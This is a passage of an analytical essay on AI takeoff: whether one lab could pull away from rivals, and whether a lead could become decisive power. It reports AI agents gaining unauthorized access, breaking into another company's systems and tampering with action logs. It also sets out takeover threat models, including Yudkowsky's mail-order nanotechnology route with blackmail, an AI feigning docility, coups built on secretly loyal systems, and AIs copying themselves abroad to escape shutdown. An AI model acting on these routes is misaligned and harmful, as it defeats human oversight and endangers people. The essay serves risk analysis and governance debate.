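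Voluntary reporting is least reliable during a takeoff, when it would matter most. A company slightly ahead of its competitors may gain from publishing impressive numbers, but one whose AI has begun to speed up its research dramatically has more reason to stay quiet, since its figures might alarm governments or help competitors decide what to work on. Almost all the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some kind of transparency, although they were divided on whether governments should set limits that AI must not cross. Several suggested mandatory reports on how much of AI research is automated, and more information about internal deployment.

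A company could follow such rules without revealing its methods. It could report the date its staff began using a model, the model's scores on standard tests, and the share of research compute that AI agents use. Outsiders could then see whether the gap between internal and public models was growing. These figures would also show competitors how far behind they were, which might make them race harder. A company could avoid this by reporting to a government office first and publishing after a delay, but the delay would have to shorten as research sped up.

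## Whether one project would pull away from the others

A company that automates its research first could end up far ahead of its rivals, or they could follow so closely that nobody gets much of a lead. In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky expected one project to leave the rest of the world behind, while Hanson expected progress to spread across many projects and the wider economy. So far the leading AI companies have stayed close together, as Hanson would have predicted. But if AI research begins to speed itself up, a lag of a few months could turn into a very large gap.

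### Engelbart's tools

Hanson noted that people use tools to make other tools, so two tools that help improve each other can get better together. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually ended quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked why a burst among AI tools should stay inside one small team.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and then led a skilled team that tried it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team had an enormous head start on one of the most important technologies of the century, but its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving those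 tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson blamed the lack of a large community to supply the many small insights that tools need.

Hanson then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. The table applies some of them to today's AI companies.

| Factor | Effect on the winner's lead | AI companies in 2026 |
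|---|---|---|
| Information leaks | Smaller | Rivals can study released products, but companies hide their training methods |
| Shared standards and designs | Smaller | The companies all build similar neural networks |
| Dependence on the same suppliers | Smaller | They buy chips from the same few firms |
| A few crucial design choices | Larger | Most gains come from many small improvements, though a few have been large |
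| Earlier wins that help with the next one | Larger | A better model speeds up work on its successor |
| Unequal resources | Larger | Some companies have far more chips than others |
| Legal barriers to sharing | Larger | Export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy |

Hanson thought these factors had changed over history. The form of life that now covers the Earth seems to have eliminated every other form without a trace. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

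Yudkowsky agreed with the factors and added others. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this factor and the advantage from earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. A seed AI's improvements would make the AI itself better at research, whereas Engelbart's hypertext did not give his staff better brains. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the new factor, and he didn't see why AIs should gain more from earlier wins than a team of people with good tools.

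Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how easily AIs could share improvements. Hanson expected successful AI designs to converge on common standards, so that AIs able to exchange improvements would beat those that couldn't. Yudkowsky thought AIs with different designs would have trouble exchanging even simple concepts. He added that computers are harder to share than a good design, which any number of projects can use, and that an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended machines could then defend them against other AIs.

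### Nations and chimpanzees

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, devoted a section to local and distributed explosions. Even if knowledge helps people find more knowledge, the country that knows the most doesn't pull further and further ahead of the others, because discoveries cross borders and a country that is behind can grow quickly by importing what others have learned. Our ancestors, however, did pull further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because none of their genetic improvements reached the chimpanzee gene pool. So a strong feedback loop produces a runaway leader only if the gains stay where they were made.

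The size of a project relative to the world economy also matters. Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson, who had not confirmed it, the view that any single AI would be insignificant beside an economy of more than seven billion people. On this view, the world's research would advance AI much more than one AI could advance itself. Growth could still be extraordinary, and Hanson had predicted that the world economy might come to double in between a month and a year, but no single project would be responsible for it. Yudkowsky answered that a self-improving AI could reinvest its gains almost immediately, without waiting for new chip factories.

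Hanson's argument about size was much stronger when all researchers were human. With the millions of automated researchers that Chan and colleagues expect, one company could do more research than the rest of the field combined, at least until its rivals automated too.

### How close the companies are

The Epoch Capabilities Index put the leading public models only a few points apart in the spring of 2026. The scores come from Epoch AI:

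| Model | Company | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April | 158 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February | 157 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 April | 156 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April | 155 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | Moonshot, China | 20 April | 152 |

The differences among the top four are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5.5's range, for example, runs from 155 to 166. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

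This gap varies by task and date. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found in August that the gap in cyber capabilities was four to seven months and closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

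These lags count the months since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. They don't show how long open models will need to reach today's best score. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, matching what GPT-5.4 had scored 3.4 months earlier. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. If the leader suddenly speeds up, a lag measured this way takes a while to grow. Public scores also leave out any model a company has kept for its own use.

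METR's estimate of the recent speed-up was higher for Anthropic alone than for all developers together. This may mean Anthropic is starting to pull away, though METR gave other possible explanations for the difference.

Hanson has mostly been right so far. AI companies have made progress through many improvements, their designs have converged, useful ideas have spread, and no basement team has taken everyone by surprise. But people have done nearly all of the research, and Yudkowsky's prediction was about what would happen once AI did it. The nearly equal scores of four companies are therefore good evidence about the period before a takeoff, but weak evidence about whether one project would pull away during it.

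### What a four-month lag becomes

Suppose that two companies automate all of their research, and one follows four months behind the other on the same path. The growth equation with Chan and colleagues' average values makes software improve at a rate proportional to A^1.39, where A is software quality. If the leader's first doubling takes 4.5 months, its advantage after t months is:

leader's software ÷ rival's software = (1 + 4/(19 − t))^2.56

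The 4 is the lag in months, the 19 is the month in which software quality would become infinite under the equation, and 2.56 is 1 divided by 0.39. The table compares this case with two in which progress does not accelerate.

| Months since the leader automated | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 (with β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 times better | 1.85 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.85 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 1.85 | 1.6 |
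| 15 | 5.9 | 1.85 | 1.5 |
| 17 | 17 | 1.85 | 1.5 |

The rival is four months behind throughout, so the gap between them is the progress the leader made in the last four months. When r is 1.39, this gap grows from less than one doubling at the start to about four doublings at month 17. When r is 1, it stays constant. When r is 0.7, the leader is slowing down, so the gap gradually shrinks. The columns start at different values because each assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which implies a different rate of progress beforehand.

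An observer would have trouble telling these cases apart for most of the first year. After six months, the leader's advantage is 2.0 in one case, 1.85 in another and 1.8 in the third. Nearly equal projects in late 2026 would therefore be consistent with all three.

The 17-fold gap depends on the suspiciously high λ of 1.40. With a λ of 1 and the same r, the gap would be only about 4-fold after 17 months. A 17-fold gap in software means that the leader could, for example, run 17 times as many equally good AI researchers on the same chips, not that its model is 17 times smarter.

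The gap also can't grow forever because, as Ord argues, rounds of improvement can't keep getting shorter. If progress reached ten times its original pace and then got no faster, each doubling would take about two weeks, and a rival four months behind would end up trailing by nearly nine doublings, or a factor of almost 500. The rival would catch up only by reaching the limits of what software can do, four months after the leader.

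The company with the most computing power may be better placed to pull away than the one that automates first. If the rival had twice as many chips as the leader, it could run twice as many AI researchers at any given level of software. Under the same equation, it would overtake the leader after about two and a half months, or four months if λ were 1.

The gap between projects can grow rapidly without an especially fast takeoff. In a 2019 online post, Kokotajlo considered Christiano's idea that the arrival of advanced AI might resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Many people thought such a gradual, shared transition would prevent any project from getting a decisive lead. Kokotajlo replied that speeding up history also makes each month of lead more valuable. Some countries stayed decades ahead of others during the Industrial Revolution, and at a hundred times that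 speed, four months would contain more than thirty years of industrial progress. This is a good argument that a gradual takeoff need not be a distributed one. But the analogy can't show that a lead would last, because countries had trouble copying whole industries, while a company can copy a model's weights in hours if it can gain access to them.

### Copying, theft and the labour market

A rival can avoid rediscovering everything by reading the leader's papers, testing its products, hiring its staff or stealing its models. But a four-month lag already means that the rival matches the leader's discoveries four months later. To stay equally close in quality, the rival would need to copy faster and faster. In the accelerating case above, keeping the leader's advantage at 1.6 times would require a lag of about six weeks by month 12 and less than two weeks by month 17. If the rival cut its lag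 to one month and kept it there, the leader would be 2.8 times ahead in month 17 instead of 17 times.

Hiring has been one of the easiest ways for ideas to spread among AI companies, since researchers take what they know with them. This would probably work less well once AIs do the research. A company can't hire away a rival's AIs, and the people it can still hire may understand only part of what those AIs have found.

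Theft could move a rival furthest in the shortest time. A stolen model contains the result of every improvement up to that day, and the thief can put it to work on research immediately. But the thief still needs enough chips to run it, as well as the training code and internal tools. After a single theft, the leader can tighten security and pull ahead again. Fear of theft may also make the leader share less with everyone.

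Suppliers would also spread some of the leader's gains. Chipmakers sell to several AI companies, so a chip that one AI company helped improve may soon run its rivals' models. Improvements to a company's internal software would spread much less this way.

Automation may do the most to keep one project from pulling away, because rivals can use AI to copy as well as to invent. As models get better at reproducing published results, a rival that learns only that an idea works could have thousands of agents look for a way to do it, and it is usually easier to find something when you know it exists. It is unclear whether this would shorten the rival's lag as fast as the leader's progress accelerated, and that is probably the most important open question for the two-company calculation.

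### When the whole field feeds itself

In the calculation, each company's loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the possibility that no company's loop is strong enough but the field's is. His model uses a reproduction number that works like Fermi's k, with a threshold of 1. The number compares how much an AI improvement raises the productivity of later research with how much harder further progress becomes.

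Companies also help one another improve by watching competitors, reusing software, recruiting from the same labour market and sometimes using the same models. Suppose there are three companies, and each improvement at one of them produces 0.6 of a further improvement there and 0.25 at each of the other two. A company working alone would see its progress fade, because each improvement would produce only 0.6 of another. But across the field, each improvement produces 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 further improvements, so the field's progress accelerates.

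Burtsev simulated three ways of organizing the field:

| Setting | Research effort | Delay before a gain feeds back | Years to human-level AI | Years from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open field that shares a lot | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs with extra funding | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.4 |

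In the closed setting, the leading laboratory starts exactly at the threshold, the others start below it, and the gaps between them grow. In the open setting, every laboratory starts below the threshold, yet they speed up together and have the shortest final stretch despite the least research effort. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured how strongly one AI company's improvements raise another's productivity, so the years are poor forecasts. The useful result is that a distributed takeoff could be faster than a local one.

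The model raises problems for both sides of the 2008 debate. Even if Hanson is right that innovations spread through the whole field, the field could still have an intelligence explosion. And a company that kept its discoveries to itself to gain a lead might slow everyone down, including itself. The historical estimates of r come from whole research fields, where each group benefits from the others' work. A company that cut itself off would need its AI researchers to make up for the lost outside work before it could move any faster.

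The spread of ideas between companies also affects how outsiders should look for an intelligence explosion. METR studied the acceleration at one company. Even if no company's loop is strong enough to sustain itself, the field as a whole could be past the threshold, and inspecting companies one at a time could miss this. To check for this, inspectors would have to measure how quickly ideas move between companies and how useful they are to the companies that receive them.

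### Limits that only close rivals need

In July 2026, leading figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder reported that it asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to defect. If two AI companies are equally far along, one that slows down alone gives up its position without making its rival any safer. So both continue, even if both would prefer that neither did. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described the choice as "slow down and risk falling behind, or press ahead and risk losing control".

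OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported Jakub Pachocki's call for limits based on perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify the level of that limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

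Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve, a version of the same measure, and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A limit on it would miss gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns to write code and solve problems, and would push companies to spend more on that stage. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game.

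A seed AI project in the old scenario would have had no use for such an agreement, because it would have had no comparable rival and could have stopped to check its AI whenever it wanted. OpenAI, by contrast, says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent had escaped a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". A company a year ahead of everyone else could have paused for a month and lost very little.

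The proposals therefore suggest that neither company believes it has a comfortable lead. It's also possible that both are worried enough to give up a lead if they had one. Publishing the figures was a small sacrifice in any case. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

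A limit would also erase the leader's advantage. If the leader stopped at an agreed level, a rival four months behind would reach it four months later. A limit would therefore appeal most to companies that expect to fall behind. A leader that believed r was well above 1 would expect its lead to grow, so it would have the most to lose by signing, and the other companies would need its signature most.

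For the same reason, two or three American companies couldn't hold a limit for long by themselves. If open-weight developers kept to their recent pace, they would reach the agreed level within about four months and could then pass it. Governments would have to extend the limit to those developers, and might not apply it evenly. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured.

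## Whether a lead becomes decisive power

A company could make years of AI progress in a few months and still have no army or factories. To dominate the world, its AI or its leaders would have to turn better software into control over people and physical things before anyone could stop them. Yudkowsky once sketched how an AI might do this in about a week. The routes that worry researchers now would probably take longer, and some would leave power with people instead of the AI.

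### Molecular machines by mail order

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, described every step from a fast mind to a world where it has no rivals. The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008).

The argument starts with an AI that thinks much faster than people. Yudkowsky calculated that physics would allow a brain of ordinary size and temperature to run a million times as fast as ours, which would give it a year of thinking every 31 seconds. Such a mind might at first be able to act only as fast as human hands carried out its orders, but Yudkowsky argued that it would work to remove this limit. He compared it to a human civilization locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. Its people would put all their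 creativity into building faster arms.

For the AI, he thought the obvious choice was molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule and can copy themselves. He gave one imaginable way to get it:

1. The AI learns enough about how proteins fold to design DNA sequences whose proteins do particular jobs.
2. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order and ship them by courier, some within three days.
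3. It pays, blackmails or tricks somebody into mixing the contents of the vials.
4. The proteins form a crude machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
5. This machine builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until the AI has full molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky guessed that this would take about a week from the day the AI solved protein folding. He stressed that this was only the plan he had thought of, and that an AI with 19,500 years of thinking time in that week might find a better one. He cared most about the goal, which he called "rapid infrastructure", a fast way to act on the physical world at a large scale. He thought an AI with it would not need robot armies or blackmail. It could rearrange the matter of the solar system, and it would kill people without hating them if it had another use for their atoms.

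### The first mover

If one AI could do this before any other, the future would depend mainly on that AI's goals. Yudkowsky called this the first-mover effect. It assumes that the first AI to pass some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and can prevent a hostile AI from arising or doing harm if it is Friendly. He described three ways this could happen, each with a different threshold.

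| Threshold | How the first AI wins | Lead it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement that sustains itself | It reaches superintelligence within weeks, before any other project passes the threshold | Weeks |
| Rapid infrastructure | It solves protein folding three days before a rival AI, gets nanotechnology six hours before it, and disables the rival's research | Hours |
| A resource that only one AI can have | It takes over the internet's spare computers, keeps other AIs out, and then slows their makers by economic pressure, blackmail or persuasion | Long enough to take the computers |

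The second case matters most for today's companies because it doesn't require a large lead. Two projects could be almost level, and the winner would still gain decisive power. On this view, people have to get Friendliness right only once, in one place, but on the first try.

Yudkowsky also considered a world in which any single AI could destroy humanity but none could stop people from building more. Every project would then have to succeed for as long as people built AIs. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs eventually turns up, and was relieved to find such a world unlikely. If intelligence did not jump sharply, he thought people could fall back on making most AIs Friendly and letting those protect everyone from the rest.

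The winner would have a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's term. It could use this advantage to form a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine, and it could contain many people who pursue their own goals. Bostrom thought a good singleton could end arms races. But if a singleton went bad, there would be no other country to outcompete it, invade it or take in its refugees.

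An actor can have a decisive advantage without using it. Bostrom's example in *Superintelligence* is the United States, which was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell, favoured launching or threatening a first strike on the Soviet Union. In 1946 the American government instead proposed to put nuclear technology under international control, and Stalin rejected the plan.

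Bostrom also thought human conspirators would have trouble trusting one another, a problem a single AI would not have. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can shut out the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Every member therefore has a reason to keep the existing rules.

### How long the physical steps take

A lead is decisive only if its holder can turn it into control before a rival catches up. In one of Bostrom's examples, two projects each take a year to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. The leader therefore has the only superintelligence for six months. That would be plenty of time if gaining control took a week, but much too little if it required new factories.

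Events since 2008 have partly vindicated Yudkowsky on protein folding. He recalls people telling him that year that even a superintelligence probably couldn't solve it. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program with no general intelligence, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. Scientists have also used AI to design new proteins, but nobody has made proteins that form a machine that builds a better machine. The hard part of the chain therefore seems to come after protein folding, the step that sceptics doubted. This makes progress on protein folding a poor sign that nanotechnology is close, though it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since the week in his scenario begins when a superintelligence solves the problem.

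The AIs that people now expect would also gain much less extra thinking time. At the speed of Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, a week holds about seven months of thinking instead of 19,500 years. A company can run hundreds of thousands of copies, but they still have to wait for the same delivery. If a design needed a hundred rounds of testing, each based on the last and taking three days, the work would take ten months.

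Yudkowsky could answer that a superintelligence would need far fewer rounds of testing, and that the rounds would get much shorter once the first crude machine worked. This disagreement, like the one over experiments in AI research, is about how far better thinking can replace trying things out. Nobody has evidence about that at the level of ability Yudkowsky had in mind.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because people would still have to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialized materials and comply with regulations. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on its capabilities.

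These delays protect against some threats better than others. Regulations slow down companies that obey them, and slow institutions delay people who need their cooperation, but an AI or a group planning to seize power might not obey the regulations or need the cooperation. In some fields, delays also hold back defence more than attack. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer every dose of a vaccine. An AI that wanted to rule the world would need factories afterwards, but one prepared to destroy civilization without surviving to rule it would have far fewer physical steps to take and would not need a decisive strategic advantage.

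### Cyberattacks and weapons

Cyberattacks are probably the quickest way to turn software into power, because they need no couriers, laboratories or factories. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, and they give cyberspace as an example. They argue that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

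*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He is mainly concerned with which state gets it, and he thinks China still has a chance.

AI can speed up defence as well as attack in cyberspace. Chan and colleagues think attackers and defenders might keep pace with each other, and that progress in fields that favour the defender could even make the world more stable. The result would depend on whether the leader's AIs found security holes faster than everyone else's AIs fixed them. A rival a few months behind could use its own AIs to find many of the same holes in its systems, but it would have to look for them in time.

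A leader that won in cyberspace would still face other states' nuclear weapons. To dominate a nuclear-armed state, it would have to prevent retaliation, for example by disabling the other side's command systems and finding all its submarines, since a single submarine could destroy many cities. A cyber lead could therefore become decisive against companies and small states long before it became decisive against Russia, China or the United States.

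Kokotajlo's 2019 AI Impacts post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a gradual takeoff can produce a large lead. It also considers another objection, that to take over the world, one project would seemingly need more power to innovate than everyone else combined, and in a gradual takeoff everyone else would be accelerating too. During the Industrial Revolution, several nations were always near the front, and they kept one another in check.

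This objection is strong if the leader's rivals pool what they know. If they keep secrets from one another, the leader only has to stay ahead of the best of them, and it can combine everything they publish with its own secrets. The rivals could share technology once they felt threatened, but they would first have to notice the threat.

### Seizing a state from inside

A small group could gain enormous power with a much smaller lead if it aimed to take over only its own country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI would remove the main protection against this, which is that people who want to seize a state need many others to go along with them. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders. They describe three ways around this:

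- A head of state or military commander replaces people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The leaders of an AI project secretly build loyalty to themselves into its systems. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army has deployed them.
- A few executives or officials have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

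All three would help with the trust problem Bostrom described. A leader who can carry out a coup with a workforce of loyal AIs needs few human conspirators, so few people could betray the plan or push the leader aside afterwards. Bostrom had expected only a single AI to have this advantage.

Some routes could open up sooner than others. Replacing an army's soldiers with robots takes years, and everyone would see it happen. Exclusive access could come much sooner, since a company that keeps its best model for internal use gives that access to whoever runs the company. Chan and colleagues mention persuasion aimed at key decision-makers as one way to exploit such access.

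Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest models with several other organizations. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to follow the law and equipping each branch of government with AI tools to check the others. Audits are the weak point in these plans, because nobody can yet read a model's loyalties from its weights. Sharing access doesn't require this.

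A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who used AI to seize a state would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power. They would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI then handed the power back to them, that would be good evidence that somebody had aligned it.

### Power through factories

Some intelligence explosions would need much more than one company's datacenters. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three types by how much of the work behind AI must be automated before progress accelerates.

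| Type | What AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Who would control it | Countries most likely involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a model, about three months | Owners of the best algorithms and the existing chips | United States |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Putting new designs into production, many months | The same owners, with influence for chip suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands |
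| Full-stack | The above, plus building and running chip factories | Building a factory, years | The above, plus owners of mines, power plants and construction firms | The above, plus China and the Gulf states |

Forethought roughly estimates that the software type has a 50% chance of accelerating once AI does all the relevant work, the AI-technology type 75% and the full-stack type 90%. These estimates don't account for regulation or war. If they are about right, the full-stack type is the most likely to accelerate, and it also spreads power most widely. The software type could concentrate power in one country or even one company, but it is the most likely to fade before it does.

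In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold on a fixed stock of chips and then slows down. Growth speeds up again once AI can design chips and robots can build factories. A company that led the software stage would then need suppliers in several countries, any of which could demand a share of the gains or refuse to deliver. Forethought suggests that states with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation might do best at this stage, and that authoritarian governments might be able to build faster.

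In another scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months. AI then invents ways to shorten the delays in making chips, so the industrial stage also starts fast. The suppliers would have far less time to use their leverage, though the leader would still depend on their machines at first.

Controlling AI progress also isn't the same as controlling the world. A company with the only superintelligence might get rich by selling designs, medicines and advice, and buy factories with the money. It would have great influence, but a government could still tax, regulate or seize it until the company or its AI could resist by force.

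### Who would hold the power

In Yudkowsky's chapter, the AI holds the power from the start. He told its designers not to assume they could monitor it against its will, rewrite it, threaten it with military force or control its rewards. Their influence would end once they had chosen its goals.

In 2014, Bostrom thought that a project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, but that the system itself would hold the more immediate power and might turn on its makers. In his scenario, the AI hides its growing abilities from its programmers and pretends to be docile until it no longer needs them.

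Human holders of decisive power became easier to imagine once companies had AI that mostly does what its users ask. The person giving the instructions, such as a chief executive, president or general, then matters a great deal. In the automated company, people also keep roles from which they could take control, such as deciding which model does the next round of research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still expect the AI to end up with the power. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that no one who built a superintelligence with anything like current methods could control it, so no company or country could win by building it first.

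The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is some reason to take this seriously. Chan and colleagues recount that OpenAI's agents obtained unauthorized internet access, broke into another company's systems and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Nobody had told them to do so, but they were working on a cybersecurity test and seem to have done it mainly to learn how the test was scored. The incident showed that AI can escape its makers' limits, which is only the first step in the chain Yudkowsky described.

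A chief executive can use a superintelligence to seize power only if it reliably obeys, while an AI can seize power for itself only if it doesn't. Better alignment therefore reduces the risk of an AI takeover but may increase the risk of a human one, unless the AI also refuses orders to help with a coup. Both could happen in sequence, with a leader using obedient models to take over a country and then losing it to a successor AI that those models trained.

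### Rivals who strike first

A hidden seed AI team would have had no reason to fear an attack. Yudkowsky wrote in his chapter that AI has no large visible installations like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and that only a lack of knowledge protects people from the danger. Automated AI research needs datacenters that cover large sites and draw as much electricity as cities, so a foreign government would know where to attack.

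*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state trying to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper calls this form of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the datacenters. Even a rival with weaker AI could deter the leader if it were able to damage the leader's AI.

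This could stop a lead from becoming decisive, but only if a rival acts after it sees the danger and before the leader can defend itself. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and could estimate the company's speed-up only to within a factor of about two. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. A government that waited for proof might act too late, but if it acted on a forecast, it might bomb a company in a nuclear-armed state when that company's progress was about to stall anyway.

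A leading company or state that expects sabotage also has reasons to hide its progress, spread its work across more datacenters and hurry through the dangerous period, each of which would make its rivals more nervous. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share incident reports, run war games and clarify in advance whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated AI research. They also recommend agreements against destabilizing uses of AI and research on how to verify compliance.

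### The June 2026 withdrawal

A government can stop a company on its own territory without military force. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

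The episode is good evidence that a state can quickly act against a leading AI company with powers it already has. Anthropic had some of the best models in the world, but this did not let it refuse. Even with a lead of a few months in software, it still needed chips, electricity, staff, customers and bank accounts, and the government could interfere with all of them.

A company with a far larger lead would depend on the same things at first, so the government could probably still shut it down if it acted early enough. But the larger lead would change how much the government wanted to. If the company's AI were finding enemy submarines or protecting the power grid, officials might fear losing it more than they feared the company. They might prefer to take over the AI, which would give the government any decisive advantage. The company could also use its AI to influence the officials who would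 have to order a shutdown.

Removing a model from the market doesn't stop an intelligence explosion, because the company can still use the model internally to speed up its research. A rule that gives officials access 30 days before release doesn't cover a model the company never releases. To slow the research, a government would have to order the company to stop using its own AI and check datacenters to see whether it had obeyed.

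The order also worked because Anthropic's managers were willing to comply with it. An AI that had secretly copied itself onto computers in other countries would have no managers for the Commerce Department to give orders to. Officials could still ask cloud companies and foreign governments to find and delete the copies, but all of them would have to cooperate, and the AI could keep moving in the meantime.
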